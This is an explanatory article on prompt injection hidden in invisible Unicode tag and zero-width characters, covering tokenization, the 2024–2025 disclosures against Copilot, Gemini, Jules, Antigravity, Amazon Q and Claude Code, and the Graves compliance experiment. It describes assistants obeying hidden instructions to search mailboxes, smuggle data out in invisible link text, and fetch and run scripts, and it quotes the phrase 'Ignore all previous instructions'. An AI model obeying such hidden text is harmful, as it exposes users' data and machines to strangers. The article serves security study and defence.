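# Prompt injection hidden in text encoding: how disguised instructions pass filters and come to be obeyed

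## How text reaches a language model and where instructions can hide

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The attacker words text that the model should only process, such as an email to be summarised, so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, the developer of a translation service might instruct the model to translate whatever follows into French, and an attacker might submit text telling it to skip the translation and print a sentence of the attacker's choosing. The attack succeeds if the model prints that sentence. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name in September 2022, borrowing from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

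In a direct injection, the attacker types text into the application, which usually puts the developer at risk by overriding the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the text arrives inside content the model handles for someone else, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Kai Greshake and colleagues described a series of indirect injections in 2023. These attacks have become more serious as assistants have begun reading their owners' mail and acting on it, because the victim may never have seen the harmful text.

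Most injections are written in plainly readable words. Some are hidden by formatting, like the white-on-white sentences that job applicants have put in résumés for screening software to read. Others are hidden in the numbers that computers use to represent text. They are possible because a person, a filter and a model each work from a different version of the same message.

### Code points, bytes and the picture on the screen

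Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for text, assigns every character a number called its code point. The standard notation for a code point is "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16, which uses the letters A to F as extra digits). The letter A is U+0041 and the letter a is U+0061. Before text goes into a file or across a network, an encoding turns the code points into bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters, which cover English letters, digits and basic punctuation. Other characters up to U+FFFF take two or three bytes, and those above U+FFFF take four.

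Rendering software then turns the code points into what a person sees, using shapes from a font. Several code points can produce a single picture, and some produce none. The emoji for the flag of Wales, for example, appears on a phone as one small flag with a red dragon, but it is stored as seven code points, some of which have no picture of their own.

| Code point | Character | ASCII counterpart | UTF-8 bytes |
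|---|---|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | black flag | none | F0 9F 8F B4 |
| U+E0067 | tag letter g | g | F3 A0 81 A7 |
| U+E0062 | tag letter b | b | F3 A0 81 A2 |
| U+E0077 | tag letter w | w | F3 A0 81 B7 |
| U+E006C | tag letter l | l | F3 A0 81 AC |
| U+E0073 | tag letter s | s | F3 A0 81 B3 |
| U+E007F | end tag | none | F3 A0 81 BF |

All seven lie above U+FFFF, so the flag occupies 7 × 4 = 28 bytes. The plain letters "gbwls" would occupy five.

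Everything after the black flag is a tag character, from a block running from U+E0000 to U+E007F that mirrors ASCII. Under the Unicode Consortium's emoji specification, software should subtract E0000 from each tag letter to get the ordinary letter, then check the result against a list of region codes. "gbwls" is the code for Wales within Great Britain, and the end tag closes the sequence. Support is optional. California, Ontario and Normandy also have valid codes, but of the specification's examples, only England, Scotland and Wales are recommended for general use.

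Software that supports tag sequences but has no image for a particular flag should show the black flag with some sign that an image is missing. Software that doesn't support tag sequences shows a plain black flag, and the other six code points are invisible. Without the black flag, a run of tag characters is invisible, whatever its length.

According to the Unicode Consortium's core standard, tag characters were meant to label plain text by language. This proved complicated and unnecessary, and version 5.1 of the standard deprecated them. Version 9.0 gave them their present use in emoji. The standard states that they "can express only tag values and never textual content itself", and that software can therefore identify and ignore them with trivial code. That is true of their intended use, but a program that does not ignore them receives a second copy of the English alphabet that most screens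 do not show.

The invisibility is deliberate. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends showing a visible stand-in, such as an empty box, for most characters that a system cannot draw. For "default ignorable" characters, it recommends showing nothing, not even a gap. These include zero-width characters, which take no space on screen, soft hyphens, and the marks that control left-to-right and right-to-left writing. Many of them have legitimate uses. Zero-width joiners and non-joiners control how letters connect in Persian and Hindi, and joiners also combine several emoji into one, so a program that deletes every invisible character will damage harmless text.

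In practice, whether text is invisible depends on the program that displays it as well as on the characters, so a sender cannot be sure of the result. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on a linguistics blog, linked to a file containing the blog's name in tag characters between two square brackets. The author's browser showed an empty pair of brackets. A script that lists code points found twelve tag characters inside, and a commenter who printed the raw bytes found four bytes for each, as UTF-8 requires. Other readers opened the same file and saw a string of accented letters and boxes. Another commenter traced the difference to browsers that had decoded the file with an old Windows encoding instead of UTF-8.

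### What a keyword rule receives

A detector is a rule or classifier that checks text for attacks before a model receives it. The simplest detectors search for fixed strings. If a message contains the Welsh flag, a search for "Wales" or even "gbwls" finds nothing, because the search compares character numbers, and the tag letter g (U+E0067) has a different number from the ordinary letter g (U+0067).

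Characters in the tag block are invisible to a person but among the easiest things in a message for a program to find, if it is written to look for them. However, they also have a legitimate use in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, each of which contains six. Microsoft's researchers ran into this problem when they wrote a rule to find hidden text in email. The first version flagged any code point in the block, so it kept firing on legitimate messages that contained these flags. The researchers had to exclude the flags before the rule was of much use.

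### What a tokenizer receives, and what it passes on

A language model takes a list of integers as input, not letters or bytes. A program called the tokenizer makes this list by splitting text into pieces called tokens and looking up the number, or token identifier, for each one. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a programming guide, includes about the simplest possible scheme, in which every character gets its own integer and a reverse table turns the integers back into text. This produces long sequences of tokens that each carry little meaning. Giving every whole word its own number instead requires a huge vocabulary, which still has no entry for a word nobody has seen before.

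Practical tokenizers fall in between, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. *Tokenization algorithms*, in Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used Transformers library, covers three methods for choosing the fragments: byte pair encoding (BPE), WordPiece and Unigram. Hugging Face's online course teaches all three on the same toy collection of text, in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The word "bugs" is not in the collection, so it can be used to test how each method splits an unseen word.

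BPE, the method used by Llama, Gemma and the early GPT models, builds its vocabulary from single characters by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. In the example in Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, the pair u and g occurs 20 times, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The next are "un", with 16 occurrences, and "hug", with 15. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "bugs" starts as b, u, g, s and becomes b, ug, s, because only the merge of u and g applies.

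WordPiece, the method of BERT and its relatives, also merges pairs but ranks them differently. It divides the count of a pair by the product of the counts of its two parts:

score = frequency of pair ÷ (frequency of first part × frequency of second part)

For u and g that is 20 ÷ (36 × 20), or 1/36. For g and s it is 5 ÷ (20 × 5), or 1/20. So "gs" wins the first merge, although the pair is four times rarer, because s never occurs in this collection without a g before it. The splitting step differs as well. WordPiece forgets its merges and keeps only the finished vocabulary, then takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. With the small vocabulary in Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, "bugs" comes out as b, u, gs. (Google never released its training code, so the course's account of that part is a reconstruction.)

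Unigram, which T5 and XLNet use, starts with a large set of candidate fragments and removes those least needed to encode the collection. Each fragment's probability is its share of all fragment occurrences, and the tokenizer picks the split with the highest product of probabilities. In Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, the occurrences in the starting vocabulary add up to 210. Splitting "bugs" into b and ugs gives 4/210 × 5/210, or about 0.00045, and splitting it into bu and gs gives the same. BPE's split into b, ug and s scores roughly a tenth of that, because each extra token adds another division by 210. The program breaks the tie by choosing whichever split it meets first, though ties are rare in a collection of realistic size.

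One four-letter word, then, has at least three defensible splits, and a filter built on one method does not split text into the same pieces as a model built on another. Even with a single vocabulary, a word can be split in more than one way. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Tokenization* write the word "hugs", with its leading space, as either the identifiers 20 and 12 or the identifiers 1, 16 and 12. The encoding procedure picks one of these, but the model accepts any list of valid identifiers.

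Tokenizers differ more sharply in how they handle characters missing from their vocabulary. Basic BPE replaces only the missing character with an "unknown" token and keeps the rest of the word, while WordPiece replaces the entire word. Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 introduced and many later models adopted, avoids the problem by starting from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters, so it can represent any text.

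The tokenizer determines whether the letters encoded in the Welsh flag reach the model. A byte-level tokenizer turns the flag into at most 28 tokens, fewer if training produced merges that cover some of the bytes, and the letters g, b, w, l and s remain recoverable from the identifiers. A WordPiece tokenizer with no tag characters in its vocabulary may return a single "unknown" token, which loses the letters. Many tokenizers also normalise the text first, meaning that they rewrite it into a standard form, and some forms of normalisation delete invisible characters. Hugging Face's *Components* lists this step as optional, so an outsider cannot assume that a given tokenizer performs it.

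### How a conversation becomes one sequence

In a chat assistant, the developer writes a system message with standing instructions, the user asks questions, tools return results, and the model replies. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. A chat template converts the conversation into that sequence and separates the messages with control tokens, which have reserved identifiers and mark structure instead of spelling words. GPT-2 had only one control token, which marked the end of a text. The rest of its 50,257-entry vocabulary consisted of 256 byte values and 50,000 merges. Chat models need more control tokens to mark where each kind of message begins and ends.

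In the translation service, the sequence would begin with a marker that opens the system message, followed by the tokens of the developer's instruction and a closing marker. The user's turn would come next, with its own opening marker, the tokens of the text to translate, and a closing marker. The sequence would end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model would start predicting from there. The application also puts any email or web page it fetches into the same sequence, sometimes between markers for a tool result and sometimes directly in the user's turn.

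The software that splits text is often separate from the software that knows a particular model's conventions. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* describes the company's core tokenizer library as a general engine that converts text to identifiers and back and leaves those conventions to other code. This division is sensible, but it leaves room for a mistake. A careful application converts each message to identifiers as plain text, then inserts the control tokens itself. If a stranger's email contains the characters that spell a marker, they become ordinary tokens, as harmless as any other punctuation. The mistake is to join the messages and markers into one long string before converting it. Nothing in that string shows who typed which marker, so the stranger's characters can receive the reserved identifier. A forged turn is text that an outsider has shaped to pass for a message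 from the system, the user or a tool. Experiments are needed to determine how much weight a model gives to one.

Even if control tokens were handled perfectly, a standard language model would not strictly separate instructions from data. It converts every token identifier into a list of numbers and applies the same arithmetic at all positions to predict the next token. No position has a marker that prevents the model from acting on the text there. Models tend to give more weight to the system message than to a sentence in an attachment because training rewarded it, but this learned tendency can fail on inputs unlike those in training.

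A programmer can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the data cannot run as a command whatever it contains. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a similar fix, because language models do not distinguish data from instructions, and advised developers to concentrate on reducing the risk and the impact. Users also often want a model to treat data as instructions, for example when they ask an assistant to follow the set-up steps in a manual.

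### Four questions about any hidden instruction

For a disguised injection to work, several things have to go right for the attacker, and each is a separate question of fact:

1. Does a person see the text?
2. Does a detector catch it?
3. Can the model read it?
4. Does the model obey it?

The answer to one of these questions does not settle the next, as the flag shows. Its tag letters are invisible to a reader but obvious to a rule that checks the tag block, so hiding text from people does not hide it from filters. Text that a filter misses may also be unreadable to the model, either because the disguise scrambled the words for both or because the model's tokenizer reduced them to "unknown". The text may also be removed before it reaches the model. The Language Log post reports that WordPress, the software behind many blogs, seemed to strip tag characters from whatever it stored.

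A model that can decode an instruction hidden in an email might obey it, but it might also ignore it or mention in its summary that the email contains a strange hidden sentence. That last response is close to the best outcome for a defender. Models also sometimes obey injected instructions in visible text, where encoding plays no part.

The distinction matters most when interpreting reported results. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but they define success differently. Some count every attempt that gets past a detector, while others count only those in which the model follows the hidden instructions. An attack can therefore have a high success rate by the first definition and a rate of zero by the second.

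## Invisible text in chat assistants: the 2024 discovery and the vendors' responses

On January 11, 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter in which a short, ordinary-looking text led ChatGPT to draw a picture. The text contained instructions in tag characters, which did not appear on screen. Any checks between the text box and the model let these characters through, and ChatGPT followed the instructions by calling DALL-E, the image generator that OpenAI had connected to it.

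Another Twitter user soon found the same weakness in Grok, Twitter's own chatbot, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. The threat intelligence team at Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, wrote the post. One of the team's worries was that people would paste hidden text into a chatbot themselves. Many websites collect useful prompts for others to copy, and a visitor could copy one that contained invisible text and paste it all into a private chat. At the time, the team saw little evidence that anyone except researchers was using the technique.

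The Cisco post credits the researcher Rich Harang with an explanation that begins with the tokenizer splitting the hidden text into tag markers and the original letters. This description is loose, because each tag letter is a single character. In UTF-8, each lower-case tag letter takes four bytes. The first three are the same for every letter, and the last increases by one from each letter to the next in alphabetical order. A byte-level tokenizer preserves this pattern, which should be easy for a model to learn because it is so regular.

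Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, took up the discovery a few days later. In his post *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, he guessed that the models' training data had included tag characters. He also reported that models can write invisible text as well as read it. To show this, he set up a custom version of ChatGPT that printed whatever a user typed as invisible text between the words START and END. He could copy the apparently empty gap into a decoder to recover the message. In a follow-up, *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, he called the practice "ASCII smuggling", the name most later reports use.

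A common safeguard for AI systems is to have a person approve each important step. Rehberger pointed out that this can fail because someone can forward, copy or approve a message without knowing that it contains invisible text. He advised developers to strip tag characters from both the model's input and its output.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot chain

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a person's own emails and documents. On January 17, 2024, Rehberger told Microsoft that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling. Microsoft's security team closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the weakness would be more severe as part of a longer attack, but got no response. On February 10 he sent a complete attack that extracted sales figures, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. In March he showed that the same method could steal login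 codes for Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, which Rehberger published in August 2024 after Microsoft had reviewed a draft, describes the attack in full. The attacker sends the victim an email, or shares a document, that contains instructions for Copilot. When the victim asks Copilot about the email or document, Copilot follows the instructions and searches the victim's mailbox for another message without asking permission. It then writes a link to the attacker's website and adds the contents of that message to the address in tag characters, which are invisible on screen, so the link looks short and harmless. If the victim clicks it, the browser sends the whole address, including the hidden text, to the attacker's server.

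Rehberger used invisible text for a different purpose than Goodside did. The instructions in Rehberger's example email were mostly readable, although he noted that an attacker could hide those too. The tag characters concealed the stolen data in the model's output. To prevent this, an application has to check the model's output as well as its input.

The 2024 attack needed the user to click a link only because Microsoft had already fixed a flaw that let attackers steal data without a click. In 2023, Rehberger had found that Bing Chat, a predecessor of Copilot, automatically loaded images from addresses that the model wrote. An attacker could have the model put data in such an address and receive it when the image loaded.

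Each step offered a chance to stop the attack, though some of the chances were much better than others:

| Step | Safeguard that could break it | Weakness of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An email or document brings in the instructions | A detector that checks incoming content | Attackers can reword the instructions |
| Copilot treats the content as instructions | Training the model to ignore them | Training lowers the risk but gives no guarantee |
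| Copilot searches for other messages | Asking the user before each search | Frequent requests are a nuisance, and people may approve them out of habit |
| Copilot writes private data in tag characters | Stripping tag characters from its replies | The data could still travel in visible characters, which a user might notice |
| Copilot displays a clickable link to an outside site | Displaying no links, or only links to approved sites | Users lose some useful links |
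| The user clicks | Checking the full address first | The link appears in the reply of an assistant the user trusts |

Rehberger recommended the safeguards in the third, fourth and fifth rows. Microsoft did not tell him which it had adopted, and did not answer when he asked for details that other companies could learn from. By early July 2024 his attack no longer worked, and he noticed that Copilot had not displayed links for some months. The change he could see was therefore at the fifth step. Not displaying links would have stopped the theft by this route whether or not Microsoft also stripped the invisible characters, but an email could still have taken control of Copilot's answers. Rehberger wrote that prompt injection was still possible after the fix.

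SC Media's *ASCII smuggling attack exposes sensitive Microsoft Copilot data* quotes a security specialist, Soroko, who advised users to keep their software up to date and be careful with links in documents and emails, especially from unknown senders. This is sound general advice, but it doesn't fit this attack well, because the dangerous link appeared in Copilot's own reply. Rehberger noted, however, that hovering over such a link reveals that something about the address is wrong.

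### Google's answers, from 2024 to 2025

On February 22, 2024, Rehberger reported to Google that hidden instructions could influence its Gemini models. Google accepted the report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. The models of that time were not very good at following such instructions, but according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Gemini models followed them frequently after the release of Gemini 2.5 in 2025.

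That post, from August 2025, concerns Jules, a Google product that uses Gemini to work on software projects. On the code-hosting site GitHub, Rehberger wrote a task asking for one harmless comment in a program, followed by invisible text that requested an extra function and told Jules to compile and run the result. Jules drew up a plan, the software approved it automatically, and Jules carried out every step. When Rehberger tried a newer feature that hands a task to Jules through a label on GitHub, the software copied the invisible characters along with the visible ones. The plan listed the extra function, so a person who read it before it ran would have had a fair chance of catching the attack.

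In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported to Google that Gemini could read a calendar invitation differently from the person who received it. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher Viktor Markopoulos (writing as vict0ni), describes an event that appeared in the calendar as "Meeting", while Gemini told the user that the meeting was optional. Markopoulos could also make Gemini report a false description, link and organiser (Barack Obama, in one test). The victim did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read the event as soon as it was in the calendar.

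FireTail reported this to Google on September 18, and Google replied that it would take no action. In the reply, which FireTail relayed and BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes, Google wrote that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) read this as placing the responsibility on the end user, which is fair, although Google does not quite say so in the quoted passages.

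Some press reports also confused the technique with text hidden by formatting. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* described white text in a zero-size font. Such text consists of ordinary letters, which a keyword filter can find but a rule that strips tag characters leaves untouched, so the two problems need separate fixes.

Two months later, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* showed that invisible instructions in a file could make Gemini 3 download a program and run it on the computer of a developer using Antigravity, Google's new programming environment. By default, Antigravity relied on the model to identify which commands were safe. Rehberger found Gemini 3 exceptionally good at reading hidden text and wrote that Google had still not addressed the weakness in the model or in its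 API, the interface through which other software sends text to the model. On the wider problem, Google responded differently than it had to FireTail. Willison (2025) noted that a Google page for security researchers listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as "known issues" that the company was working to fix. Researchers could not claim rewards for reporting them.

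### OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon

FireTail tested its technique on six assistants. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the tag characters.

For ChatGPT, this agrees with Rehberger's account. He wrote in August 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, that OpenAI was the only company he knew of that had dealt with the problem in the model or the API. (An earlier post of his, Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, credits "a few vendors" with fixes at the API level, without naming them.)

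The two accounts of Claude conflict. In the same August post, Rehberger writes that Claude models do interpret invisible text as instructions, although the newest ones sometimes refused to follow it, and that as far as he knew Anthropic did not intend to change this. The most likely explanation is that FireTail tested finished assistants, while Rehberger tested coding tools that other companies had built on Claude. It is also hard to tell from outside why an attack fails. An assistant that ignores a hidden instruction may never have received it, or may have read it and declined, and only the first is evidence that the hidden text was stripped.

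Amazon Q Developer, the subject of the August post, is one of those coding tools. Rehberger told Amazon on July 5, 2025, that it passed tag characters to Claude unchanged, and Amazon reported the problem resolved by August 8. Amazon told him it would not issue a public advisory, but it has been more open with its customers about the general problem. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes an email assistant that deletes an entire inbox because of one invisible sentence. It advises anyone who builds an application on a language model to remove tag characters before the model receives the text, and calls such measures "fundamental components for critical generative AI applications rather than optional additions".

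Anthropic's practice had partly changed by February 2026. Rehberger was then testing Skills, files of instructions that give an AI agent a new ability. He took a Skill about secure programming from OpenAI's own collection and added an invisible instruction to fetch and run a script. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fetched and ran the script, though he had turned on automatic approval of commands. When he repeated the test on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* that he could not tell whether Anthropic had done this deliberately, and that he found no similar protection for Skills on the company's website, claude.ai. The post still names Gemini, Claude and Grok as models that interpret tag characters as instructions, and says all the major vendors had received reports of the problem over the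 previous two years.

Rehberger also scanned two public collections of Skills for invisible characters. He found emoji and some test files for security scanners, but nothing that looked like a hidden instruction.

### Whose flaw is it?

Google's reply to FireTail has some merit. The calendar attack does harm only if a user believes what Gemini says and acts on it, for instance by opening a false link. An attacker could write the same lie in visible text in the invitation, and many people would fall for that too. A user who doubted Gemini's answer could also check the calendar, where the event still had its original title. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) reports that Google had set out a layered defence against prompt injection a few months earlier. If those layers work, an extra rule for one block of Unicode might add little.

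However, the argument depends on the word "only", which Google's own products contradict. Jules and Antigravity ran code because of text that no person had seen, so nobody was deceived. Even in the calendar case, the comparison with a visible lie is weaker than it looks, because a user who reads an invitation claiming to come from Barack Obama can dismiss it, while one who hears the claim from an assistant lacks the context that would make it suspicious. Users can reasonably be expected to judge only what the software shows them.

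The main argument for blaming the model, or at least the company that supplies it, is that one weakness can affect many applications. Every application built on Gemini inherits Gemini's ability to follow invisible text. In August 2025, Rehberger described the same weakness in Jules, Amazon Q, Windsurf and Amp, four coding tools from four companies. A supplier that strips the characters in its API protects all of its customers at once, including those who have never heard of tag characters. OpenAI's fix suggests that this is practical, and its known side effect is minor, since it only turns some flag emoji black.

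The problem also gets worse as models improve. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Rehberger reported that Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed able to detect the hidden characters but not yet to interpret them as instructions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, in the same program, followed instructions in a file that looked empty. An application that was safe only because its model couldn't interpret hidden instructions can therefore become unsafe when its developer switches to a better model.

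"Fixing the model" can mean filtering the characters out in the API or training the model to refuse. The filter removes them every time, but a model trained to refuse can still read them. Rehberger treats refusals as "suggestions, and not a security boundary", because he has repeatedly found ways around them. The ability to read the characters is arguably not a flaw in itself, since a security analyst might want a model to decode a suspicious message, which is impossible if the vendor strips every tag character.

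Amazon's guidance makes whoever builds the application responsible for the defence, and the Copilot case is the best support for this. Microsoft was probably right that invisible text is a minor problem on its own. It became serious because Copilot's builders let it search a mailbox without permission and display links to any website. Builders also know what the model's supplier does not, such as which text comes from strangers, which actions cannot be undone and whether users need the Welsh flag emoji, which contains invisible characters. Fixes can be quick. Amazon needed about five weeks, and Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph, the company behind Amp, also fixed the problem in its own product.

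If the fix is left to application builders, thousands of them have to know about an obscure block of Unicode, which Amazon itself had missed in Amazon Q. The supplier's API is the better place to fix this one disguise, because one change there replaces thousands of separate fixes. But the application has to limit the damage when a model follows an outsider's instructions. Requiring a person to see and approve each search or command gives some protection against injected text, whether or not the text is visible.

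## Whether models obey text that people cannot see

The product reports of 2024 and 2025 show that some assistants have followed invisible instructions, but not how often, because a demonstration needs only one success. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026), an independent researcher, counted failures as well. The title refers to the puzzles that websites use because people can solve them and programs supposedly can't. Graves did the reverse, testing models on text that a program can read but a person can't see.

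### Thirty questions with two answers

Graves wrote 30 trivia questions on subjects such as geography, astronomy and pop culture. Each question contained an invisible instruction telling the model to give a particular answer, such as "violet", instead of the correct one. A model would have no reason to give that answer unless it obeyed the hidden text.

The experiment used two encodings. The first replaced each character with the matching tag character, and the second wrote each character's binary number as eight zero-width characters. The 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" therefore became 12 invisible characters in the first encoding and 96 in the second.

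Graves also varied how much help the model got. At the first level, nothing indicated that the question contained hidden text. At the second, Graves used the system message to tell the model that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction, but not how they encoded it. At the third, the system message contained the complete decoding rules. The fourth level kept those rules but changed the hidden instruction from a plain request to one that began "Ignore all previous instructions".

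Each of the 30 questions had eight versions with hidden text, one for each combination of two encodings and four levels, and a control version without hidden text, for a total of 270 cases. Graves ran them on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code. Most cases ran three times because the models' answers vary from one run to the next. This produced 8,308 graded outputs.

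A program graded the outputs by searching for the two answers. It counted an output as compliant only if the hidden answer appeared and the correct one did not. This rule is crude because it would count a model as having obeyed if it declined to answer and quoted the hidden word as its reason, but not if it gave both answers. The program also marked many answers to the control questions wrong, with accuracy ranging from 62% to 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 82% to 62% on these questions when it had the tool. Graves attributes the drop to wordy answers that the search failed to match, not to ignorance. Differences of a few percentage points in this experiment therefore mean little.

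### The effect of running code

The differences between models with and without the tool were much larger than that. These are the shares of hidden-text outputs that complied, averaged over both encodings and all four levels of help:

| Model | Without code execution | With code execution | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 1.07 |
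| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.18 |

Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, 0.8 is a large effect, and four of the five models exceed it. Graves also reports odds ratios, the highest of which is 186, for GPT-5.2. That ratio is so large mostly because the model's baseline was only about one compliant output in 700.

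Running code makes the hidden text easier to decode. Without the tool, a model has to recover the letters from a long run of nearly identical tokens as it predicts its answer, and one mistake can spoil a word. A program looks up each character's number, applies the same rule every time and prints the result. The model then receives the printed words as ordinary text before it responds. Graves found that the compliant outputs from models with the tool typically contained explicit decoding code.

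The tool can help only if the invisible characters reach the model as distinguishable tokens, because the model presumably has to copy them into its program before it can decode them. The two providers' models differed in which encoding they read more readily, so a filter for one kind of invisible character isn't enough. Graves suspects the models differ because of their tokenizers or training data, but the experiment did not test this.

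Graves gives an overall ranking that is labelled as results with tools on but almost certainly combines both conditions. In it, Sonnet complied 47.4% of the time, Opus 30.1%, Haiku 25.0%, GPT-5.2 10.3% and GPT-4o-mini 0.9%. These figures don't match the tools-on column above, but they nearly match the averages of the two columns, which are 44.1%, 28.9%, 25.0%, 10.4% and 0.9%. Unequal numbers of repetitions could account for the small gaps. Including the control questions could not explain the mismatch with the tools-on column, since that would lower Sonnet's 71.2% only to about 63%. Anyone who quotes the ranking as the rate for models with tools will understate the effect by about half, though the order of the models is the same either way.

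### What happened without hints

The averages in the table depend heavily on the mix of conditions Graves chose. Six of the eight hidden-text versions came with a hint in the system message. With neither a hint nor the tool, compliance was at most 1.1% for any model. With the tool but no hint, it ranged from 0% to 11%. The most susceptible combinations of model, encoding and hint reached 98% to 100% with the tool.

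Sonnet's average of 71.2% with the tool therefore combines very high and very low compliance rates, and is not a rate anyone is likely to see in practice. If Sonnet complied at most 11% of the time in each of the two versions without hints, it must have averaged more than 90% across the other six, where the system message pointed to the hidden text.

This matters because an ordinary attacker can't write the system message. Graves distinguishes a passive attacker, who controls only a document, email or web page, from an active one, who can also influence the surrounding prompt, perhaps through a tool's description. The tests without hints represent the passive attacker, and their results are reassuring for the models Graves tested. The sender of an email could add decoding rules in visible words, but this would alert anyone who read it, and Graves did not test whether models trust such rules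 from a stranger.

An 11% success rate is still too high for an assistant that reads a lot of mail. But it is the highest in the range, and it came from a model that could run code and was given a harmless instruction.

The low rates seem to conflict with the product reports, in which Rehberger got assistants to act on invisible text with no decoding rules. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Graves tested none from Google or xAI, and Rehberger's strongest reports concern Google's Gemini. The tasks also differed. In Rehberger's test of Jules, the hidden text only added to a job the agent was already doing. Graves used hidden text to request a wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly, so obeying it meant abandoning the visible task.

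### Reading an instruction and obeying it

Compliance in this experiment combines two things:

share that complies = share that decodes the text × share of those that then obey it

A 1% compliance rate could come from a model that rarely decodes the text but obeys whenever it does, or from one that always decodes the text but almost always ignores the instruction. The first model would become dangerous once it had a code tool to decode the text, while the second would already be fairly safe. Graves's categories do not distinguish the two, because both models almost always give the ordinary answer.

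Graves proposes treating the results with hints as a measure of the ability to decode, and those without hints as a measure of spontaneous susceptibility. This is sensible, but even with full hints the rates probably understate the ability to decode, because a model that decoded the instruction and declined to follow it counted as non-compliant.

These results are also a poor guide to obedience in a real attack. The hint that the question contained a hidden instruction came in the system message, where developers normally put their own instructions, and following the hidden instruction meant only producing one harmless word. A model could reasonably have treated the task as a puzzle the developer wanted solved. Nearly perfect compliance under those conditions doesn't show whether the same model would forward someone's mail because of a hidden sentence in an attachment.

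The experiment also lacks a comparison with visible text. Suppose a model follows the invisible instruction "Reply VIOLET" inside a trivia question 4% of the time. If it follows the same instruction in visible text 5% of the time, hiding the instruction made little difference, and the low rate is due to the model's general resistance to stray instructions. If it follows the visible version 90% of the time, the model can hardly read the hidden text. Running each instruction in both forms, and separately asking the model to transcribe what it received, would distinguish these cases.

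### Openly adversarial wording

The change to "Ignore all previous instructions" comes closest to isolating obedience, since the encoding and decoding rules stay the same. Graves reports that compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, perhaps because these models had been trained to resist a familiar attack phrase. For Sonnet, it rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, and Graves suggests that the commanding tone strengthened the model's tendency to follow instructions. The difference for Haiku was not statistically significant.

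However, the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because every adversarial instruction came with complete decoding rules, while the figures for plain wording average three levels of help, including none. The paper's overall ranking supports this. Weighting Haiku's plain figure (23.7%) three times as heavily as its adversarial one (28.9%) gives exactly the 25.0% in the ranking, and the same calculation comes within half a point for the other models.

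A rough correction changes the picture for Sonnet. Without hints, no model can have averaged more than about 6% across the two tool conditions. For Sonnet's three levels to average 43.7%, the two levels with hints must have averaged at least

(3 × 43.7 − 6) ÷ 2 ≈ 62.5%

which is slightly higher than the 59.6% for adversarial wording. So the wording probably didn't make Sonnet more compliant, and the apparent rise came from the extra help. The same correction makes the fall for Opus much steeper, from at least 45% to 23.9%. The one model whose compliance does seem to have risen is GPT-4o-mini, from 0.3% to 2.7%, but the higher figure represents only about ten outputs.

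This correction assumes that Graves ran each version about equally often, which is only approximately true. The adversarial instruction is also more than four times as long as the plain one, so a model without the code tool had more chances to decode it incorrectly. Some of the decline may therefore reflect decoding errors rather than greater caution.

### What is known about current models

All five models in the experiment are now several generations old. Developers have since published many results on indirect prompt injection, but those results combine all kinds of attacks.

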